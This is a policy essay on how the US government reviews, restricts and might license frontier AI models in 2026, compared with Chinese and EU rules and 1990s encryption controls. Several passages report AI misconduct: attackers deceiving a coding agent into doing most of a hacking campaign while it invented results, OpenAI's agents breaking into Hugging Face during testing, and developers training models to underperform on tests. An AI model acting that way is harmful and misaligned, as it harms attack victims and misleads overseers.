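Capability tests identify dangerous models better than a compute threshold does, but because the capability threshold is secret, developers cannot know whether their models will cross it until officials tell them. The secrecy is partly justified, because if the tests were public, developers could train models to do badly on them, and foreign governments could learn which attacks the NSA takes most seriously.

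The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use that section to require a licence, but another clause preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, its power over exports, to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

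### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline and went through it with leading companies three days later. They did not publish it, although it was not classified. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

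*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) gives the best account of the framework's contents, based on interviews with people at the briefings. They said it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release. Officials from several agencies review the models, which stay in high-security environments during the review, with limited access for employees and detailed logs of who uses them.

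The framework does not cover open-weight models and, by its own terms, does not restrict them after release. This spares American publishers a delay, but it also leaves out the type of model that nobody can withdraw once it is released. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some smaller developers are unhappy with the exemption because they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

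### What officials have done with unreleased models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first prominent test of the voluntary approach, and it came before the framework existed. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to stagger the launch. On 26 June the company released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

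CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called this a "green light", but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

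Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites another source as saying that Washington had warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval. The official may have been right about the law, but OpenAI acted as if it needed permission.

The NSA's role grew during the summer. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In December VandeHei reported that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delayed them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

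VandeHei did not name the models or say who told him about them. His "several" might refer mainly to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. It is also unclear whether a rejected model was abandoned, changed or delayed. His report is good reason to suspect that there are cases beyond the public ones, but we can't tell from it how often the government refuses a model or why.

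Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, who is the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency.

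The task force has 120 days, ending in February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Trump administration made this demand less than two years after Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty.

### Chinese filing and European duties

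China and the European Union both have compulsory rules, but they check different things.

| | United States, August 2026 framework | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers of advanced closed models, if they choose | Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
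| Main subject of the review | Hacking ability | Content of the training data and answers | The developer's own tests and safeguards |
| Power to refuse a release | None on paper | Yes | No, but officials can restrict or recall a model later |
| Open-weight models | Left out | Covered when a company offers one as a public service | Covered above the threshold |

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company must assess its service and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, the company asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with threats to the political system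 and including discrimination and invasion of privacy. The assessment therefore mostly tests a model's answers, and would reveal little about how useful the model is to a hacker.

The process can delay a launch by months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August. In 2024 an employee of a company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed its first review for unclear reasons, and that approval took months. But the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite the filing rule. The rule applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can use a model internally or publish its weights for foreigners without waiting for approval.

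In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, a tenth of the one Biden used. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to release the model. If it breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

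These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether they delay releases. Earlier delays in Europe had other causes. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, almost four months after the United States, because the Irish data-protection regulator had raised privacy concerns.

### The case for a power to block releases

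In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed compulsory testing but disagreed about what should happen when a model fails. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation inspectors can ground an aircraft. Its tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three (The Decoder). OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate every frontier model but not to have the power to block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) points out that OpenAI's plan would also let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline.

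An evaluator that cannot block a release depends on the developer to act on bad results. A responsible company probably would, but the companies most likely to ignore a warning are also the most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

In June the government had no law written for dangerous models and fell back on export controls, which is a further argument for a statute. A statute could give officials a more suitable power and limit how they use it, by requiring them to meet a published standard, give reasons, decide by a deadline and defend the decision in court.

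The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that members of both parties introduced on 23 July, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would place the heaviest duties on developers that over three years took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess these developers. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

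Such an order requires a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The disputed bypass of Fable 5 would have fallen far short of that standard, based on the public evidence. The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not use that power to cover a dangerous model that better algorithms had made possible to train with less compute. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

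### Objections to licensing

Mandatory testing risks regulatory capture because large companies can afford tests, lawyers and delays that would ruin a small rival. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its dominance. High spending thresholds spare most start-ups, but Khan compares the testing requirement to a tollbooth that a company reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. She warns that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it was measuring. Voluntary review has the same problem, since a handful of large companies heard the details of the August framework and their smaller competitors did not.

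Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected to the framework's secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that hacks well. These objections apply to leaving the decision to the NSA, but not to a public licensing system. But VandeHei believes that no other federal agency has the expertise to test the best models thoroughly, so a civilian agency would have to borrow the NSA's staff or spend years hiring its own.

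Under OpenAI's plan, as under the encryption rules of 2000, a company could go ahead if officials missed their deadline, so an overworked agency would let dangerous models through. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, the same agency would hold up harmless models. More money would help with either problem, but agencies also lack agreed ways to measure some risks. Khan notes that nobody has agreed on how to measure loss of control, whereas aviation inspectors have had decades to work out what makes an aircraft safe. The power to block a release is therefore easier to justify for hacking risks, because testers can see whether an attack succeeds.

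A company can use a model internally for months before asking to sell it. An unreleased model was partly responsible when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Anthropic and OpenAI also used unreleased models to find weaknesses in internet cryptography. A check in the 30 days before release would have come too late in both cases. Nolan thinks the August framework may limit how the developer's own staff use the model during the review, but that would not cover their earlier use.

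Reporting duties that begin during training deal with this better than a licence to release does. Biden's order imposed such duties, and the European rules still do. California also requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers assess those risks before deciding whether to use a model themselves, and its emergency power would cover development as well as release.

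### How voluntary the reviews are

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime". The White House says companies are free to decline, but the law firm Skadden expects that those that do may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to other companies' models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Those are ordinary incentives, and a company could reasonably decide to do without them.

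Developers may also comply with requests to hold back a model because they fear losing the whole product. Anthropic reportedly refused such a request for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly before it received the export order. The refusal may not have caused the order, but Fable 5 was still switched off when OpenAI had to answer its own request, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused, even without an explicit threat. No developer is publicly known to have refused such a request and kept its model on the market.

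For the few companies that build the most capable closed models, government review before release is closer to a licence than to a request. The voluntary review of cryptography papers was much less like a licence, because the NSA could do nothing to a professor who ignored its advice. For companies that publish their weights or build less advanced models, government review is barely even a request.

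American courts have sometimes found that officials coerced compliance that was nominally voluntary. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban a book, but the distributors stopped selling those on its lists, and the court treated this as censorship. An AI developer could make a similar argument if judges accepted that releasing a model is a form of speech, a question they have not yet decided. The developer would also have to show that officials had made a threat, and the White House maintains that it has never required anyone to get permission to release a model.

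## Where frontier AI is easier to control than cryptography, and where it is harder

A frontier model is much easier to control than an encryption program while only the developer has its weights. Once somebody publishes or steals them, most of that advantage disappears. Writers who disagree about whether the encryption precedent applies to AI are often thinking of different stages, before or after the weights get out.

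### The two technologies compared

| Feature | Encryption software in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of creating it | One good programmer | Hundreds of millions of dollars | AI |
| Cost of copying it | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for anyone who has the weights | Neither |
| Capable organisations | Hundreds, in dozens of countries | A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese | AI |
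| Visible inputs | None | Chips, data centres and electricity | AI |
| Where it runs | The user's own computer | The developer's servers, or any large enough computer if the weights are open | AI, if hosted |
| Foreign alternatives | Often as strong, but awkward to use | Some months behind, but cheap and easy to use | Neither |
| Who gains from wide access | Users and the people they deal with | Users, defenders and attackers | AI, slightly |
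| How harm arises | It hides what people were already doing | It can do harmful work itself | Neither, but AI raises the stakes |

The foreign supply of open-weight models could shrink. The Center for a New American Security noted in *A Closing Door on Open Weights* that Beijing had announced draft export controls in October 2026, a possible sign that China was turning away from such models.

Industry is also less united than it was in the 1990s, when almost every large computer company opposed the encryption rules. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Nvidia, Meta, IBM and other companies published a joint statement in favour of open weights on 24 July 2026. The leading developers of closed models did not sign it, and two of them were arguing against open weights in Washington that week. They had a commercial reason to do so, because free models undercut theirs, but officials who wanted to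 restrict encryption had no comparable allies.

### The arithmetic of training and copying

The Biden administration's rules set their main threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H200's rated speed. To finish a training run of that size in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

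Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion and draw 130 to 180 megawatts. At the same rate, 32,000 chips would cost $1 billion to $1.6 billion and draw 40 to 60 megawatts, roughly ten times as much power as Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol at the centre of Britain's public AI programme. The developer has to order the chips from one of very few suppliers, find a building and get a large grid connection. Officials can notice any of these steps, and can block the chip order by refusing an export licence.

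Copying a trained model is far easier than training one. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each, is a 1.4-terabyte file, which takes about three hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The recipient doesn't need anyone's permission or a special building. If everyone with a copy sent it to one more person every three hours, there would be more than 1,000 copies within a day and a half, so controls have to work before the first copy gets out.

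A model's secret weights are easier to guard than a secret cipher because they are a much larger file. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from its servers to 10 megabits a second, a thief could copy an encryption program in seconds but would need 13 days to copy the whole model, which would give security staff a fair chance of noticing.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, though eight of the newest can do it. The 32,000 chips that train one model could run 500 copies on 64 chips each. Chip controls can therefore make large-scale use expensive, but a buyer looking for 64 chips is much harder to spot than one looking for 32,000.

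Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same performance about every eight months. If that continued, and chips did not improve at all, the example would change as follows:

| Years from now | Operations for the same performance | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
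| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10 | 3 × 10²¹ | 1 |

The trend can't be relied on to last ten years, but even four years of it would put the example within reach of a medium-sized company. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that more efficient algorithms weaken controls on hardware, and cites DeepSeek's competitive models as evidence.

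The best models remain expensive because developers spend the savings on better ones. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000 chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At the speed assumed here, it could complete the 10²⁶ run in about five days. Chip controls can help keep a rival behind the frontier, but they cannot keep a particular dangerous ability scarce for long. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) accepts that compute limits research at the frontier, but criticises compute thresholds for using a model's training compute as a measure of how useful the model is as a weapon.

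### Comparisons with nuclear technology and satellites

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The comparison covers whether each technology poses security or safety risks, has both civilian and military uses, has high barriers to entry and depends on physical things that governments can control. Nuclear technology meets all four conditions. Encryption meets the first two, but newcomers can enter the field cheaply and governments have little that is physical to control.

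Vermeer's recommendations for governing AI depend on how the technology turns out. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor, he suggests borrowing from nuclear controls. If its risks are minimal, private standards bodies could govern it, as they do the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he recommends building shared rules among researchers, as geneticists did, and warns that aggressive controls could repeat the mistakes made with encryption. A frontier model can fit the nuclear case during training and come much closer to the encryption case once someone publishes its weights.

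Nuclear history also shows that materials are easier to control than knowledge. Some American policymakers expected the United States to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States first used its own. President Kennedy later feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could. Controls on uranium, plutonium and missiles helped to slow the spread of weapons long after the basic knowledge had spread. AI chips are scarce and hard to make, like uranium, but a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied in three hours.

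Vermeer attributes the early success of encryption policy to agreement between the NSA and the universities, and its later failure to the breakdown of that agreement. This overstates the agreement's effect, because the 1981 review required very little of researchers and there is no sign that it kept an important discovery secret. His example from genetics is stronger. In the 1970s, scientists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had agreed on safety rules. Vermeer thinks this worked because the researchers were few and the dispute was narrow and technical. When campaigners called for a general pause in AI development in 2023, even many signatories ignored the appeal. The AI companies' reported pause in code-breaking research looks more like the genetics case, though the companies also had a government request to consider.

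Woodward and Rogoyski draw a different lesson from satellite navigation, where American control worked. Foreigners couldn't copy the satellites, so Russia, China and Europe spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own systems. Restrictions on a hosted model could have the same effect, because the better they work, the more reason foreigners have to pay for a substitute, and at least China can afford one.

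Woodward and Rogoyski also compare the June 2026 order with COCOM's Cold War controls. COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, while the order restricted access to a running service. A buyer keeps a machine after a policy changes, but an ally's hospital can lose access to a service overnight, so restricting a service gives more control but also does more diplomatic damage.

### Moving control from software to chips

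If officials cannot stop people from copying a model, they can try to control the machines that run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating AI chips like the materials for weapons of mass destruction, with export controls and a record of where the chips are. It cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that compute matters at any given time, but the cost of reaching a given score still falls, because developers need less compute to do so each year.

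*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that chips not only record training runs but also regularly report that they are following the rules, and that the most capable models run only on approved installations. The last rule could largely solve the copying problem, since a stolen model file would be useless without approved hardware.

Such a rule would not work on existing chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* replies that new chips would gradually replace them, just as governments phased out leaded petrol over years. But Chinese chipmakers would have to join in, and they have little reason to. And if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, old chips could run dangerous models until they wear out.

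Some critics expect AI controls to fail as the encryption rules did. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the end of the June order showed how hard it is to restrict a model when comparable abilities are available elsewhere. That may be true, but the order ended too soon to test it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) recommends that the government abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and do serious unintended harm.

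An article in Just Security argues that export controls cannot decide who leads in AI, because developers worldwide share and adapt open-weight models, but accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can work at the right points in the supply chain. These critics and the supporters of chip controls disagree less than the encryption analogy suggests, because encryption had no equivalent of a chip factory.

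### Protective and offensive uses

A serious weakness of the analogy is that encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a frontier model can carry out part of an attack. Encryption can help a bomber hide a plan, but the bomber still has to make the bomb. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers told the model that it was doing defensive tests, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the attackers had to check the model's results because it sometimes invented them. These details come from Anthropic, and nobody has independently verified how successful the campaign was.

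Vermeer also thinks the national security risks people are considering for AI are larger than those from the spread of encryption. Larger risks strengthen the case for controlling frontier models, but they don't make a published file harder to copy. Someone who thinks the encryption rules were unjustified could therefore support stricter rules for AI and still expect many of them to fail for the same practical reasons.

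A control that some people can evade may achieve more with AI than it did with encryption. The encryption rules mostly stopped people who would not bother to find a better product, and few of those people were dangerous. With AI, unskilled attackers are part of the danger, because a good model supplies the skill they lack. A rule that stops only people without the money or knowledge to run a large open-weight model may still prevent some crime.

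Leaky controls would do much less against a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded gang. If a single attack could be catastrophic, stopping most potential attackers might not be enough, and the case for such controls weakens further.

### Whether defenders need the same models

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, this is the security argument of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July statement published by Microsoft (2026) and its partners. The statement also calls open-weight models an important part of the foundation for America's leadership in AI. Many of the signatories sell chips, rent out computers or publish models, so they would profit from wider use.

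There is evidence that AI helps defenders. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for it to be repaired. Until then, only attackers had known about the flaw. IBM found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach, although they may also be better run in other ways.

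Defenders do not always need the best model, however. Woodward and Rogoyski think older ones are good enough for much of the daily work, such as sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs are most urgent. The best models matter most for finding unknown flaws before an attacker does. Even then, only the people who can repair the software need access. A browser maker can use a restricted model to protect hundreds of millions of people who never use the model themselves. Encryption, by contrast, protects only the people who have it.

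*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) develops this idea as "differential access", in which developers give defenders capabilities they withhold from others. It describes three approaches with different degrees of oversight: Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the limited release of GPT-5.6 worked roughly this way.

Differential access has a weakness, because somebody has to choose the defenders. A large software company will be on the list, but a small hospital with old custom software probably won't be, and it may have no one who could use the model anyway. The claim that defenders need the same models as attackers is therefore a good argument for giving many defenders early access, including in allied countries. It is a weaker argument for publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, since that also gives them to every attacker with enough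 chips.

### What a delay is worth

A control can be useful even if it doesn't stop a technology in the end, so critics are too strict when they judge it by that outcome, as they often do. Vermeer thinks the controls on strong encryption very likely limited its worldwide spread, although motivated users still got it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue similarly that even if restricting AI ultimately fails, "it fails slowly", and a country can suffer real harm in the meantime.

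A lag of a few months matters more when models improve faster. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a test by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. At a steady rate, the number of steps would double about every seven months, so a rival seven months behind would have a model that could complete about half as many.

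In the 1990s, delay helped the NSA even if nobody else acted, because each extra month of weak encryption gave it another month of readable messages. Delaying the spread of AI models that can hack is useful mainly if defenders repair their systems in time. If attackers get an equivalent open-weight model in four to seven months, the range of recent estimates, a cloud company that repairs half of its remaining flaws every month would have about 6 per cent of them left after four months and less than 1 per cent after seven. A water utility that takes six months to repair half would still have 63 per cent after four months and 45 per cent after seven.

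Delay can also do harm. The encryption rules left weak options in products for decades. Vermeer notes that researchers found such a weakness as late as 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that public safety organisations use. Withholding a hosted model leaves no faulty equipment behind, but it takes a tool away from defenders and gives customers a reason to go elsewhere. According to Lawfare, even the American defence contractor Palantir has advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate". Officials who want a delay should therefore know what they want defenders to finish in that time.

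### How long a monopoly could last

An American state monopoly on frontier AI is not feasible while Chinese developers remain a few months behind. The United States would have to stop them from both training and publishing models, and chip controls have done neither. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that even leading supporters of chip controls do not expect them to stop China from building frontier models. These supporters hope to deny China the economic benefits of widespread AI use, which takes far more chips than building the models.

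*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more realistic arrangement, a joint project between the United States, its allies and Western companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. It points to the rising cost of computing clusters and the allies' control of the chip supply. Such a project might keep its members ahead for years if they kept control of that supply, but several governments and companies would share the lead, and China would still be close behind.

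A monopoly on a particular discovery is more plausible. If only two or three developers had a model able to find a certain attack, and they kept both the model and the attack secret, the monopoly might last about as long as their lead, which is probably months. A leak or a lucky rival could end the monopoly sooner, but it could last longer if foreign laboratories did not know what to look for.

### How long licences could work

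Licences for hosted models are easy to enforce against American companies, but each licence loses much of its value when an equivalent open-weight model appears. At the recent pace, that would take four to seven months per model. Officials could restrict each new model in turn, so a licensing system could remain useful for years even though no single restriction would. The system would remain useful for longer if Beijing stopped Chinese developers from publishing weights.

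Any licence for an open-weight model has to come before publication because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. Another, in Just Security, suggests deciding how to release each model according to its risks, since public information would still reach people who were barred from having it. Both ideas make more sense than licensing by nationality, but an American rule would achieve little if a Chinese company had already published an equally dangerous model.

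The rules would also have to survive legal challenges. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. These protections could also reduce the uncertainty that drives foreign customers away.

Licences for chips and the machines that make them could work for longer, because a rival has to build factories rather than copy a file. They could slow Chinese developers for some years if the countries that supply the equipment cooperate.

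### How long monitoring could work

Developers can monitor hosted models for as long as people use them. Anthropic noticed the 2025 hacking campaign because the attackers used its service, but only after they had attacked their targets. Serious attackers who expect to be watched can move to open-weight models, so monitoring will catch fewer of them as those models improve.

Watching for large training runs should remain possible as long as the best models need tens of thousands of chips, which could be many years, but it will become less useful for controlling any fixed level of ability. Reporting thresholds also need to be set carefully. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that Biden's 2023 order also covered data centres able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 H200s. The 32,000-chip cluster in the example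 could therefore train a model of reportable size in three months without counting as a reportable data centre, and officials would have had to rely on the developer to tell them about the model.

Monitoring what people do with open-weight models on their own machines is not feasible now. It would require chips that report on their use, installed almost everywhere, including in China.
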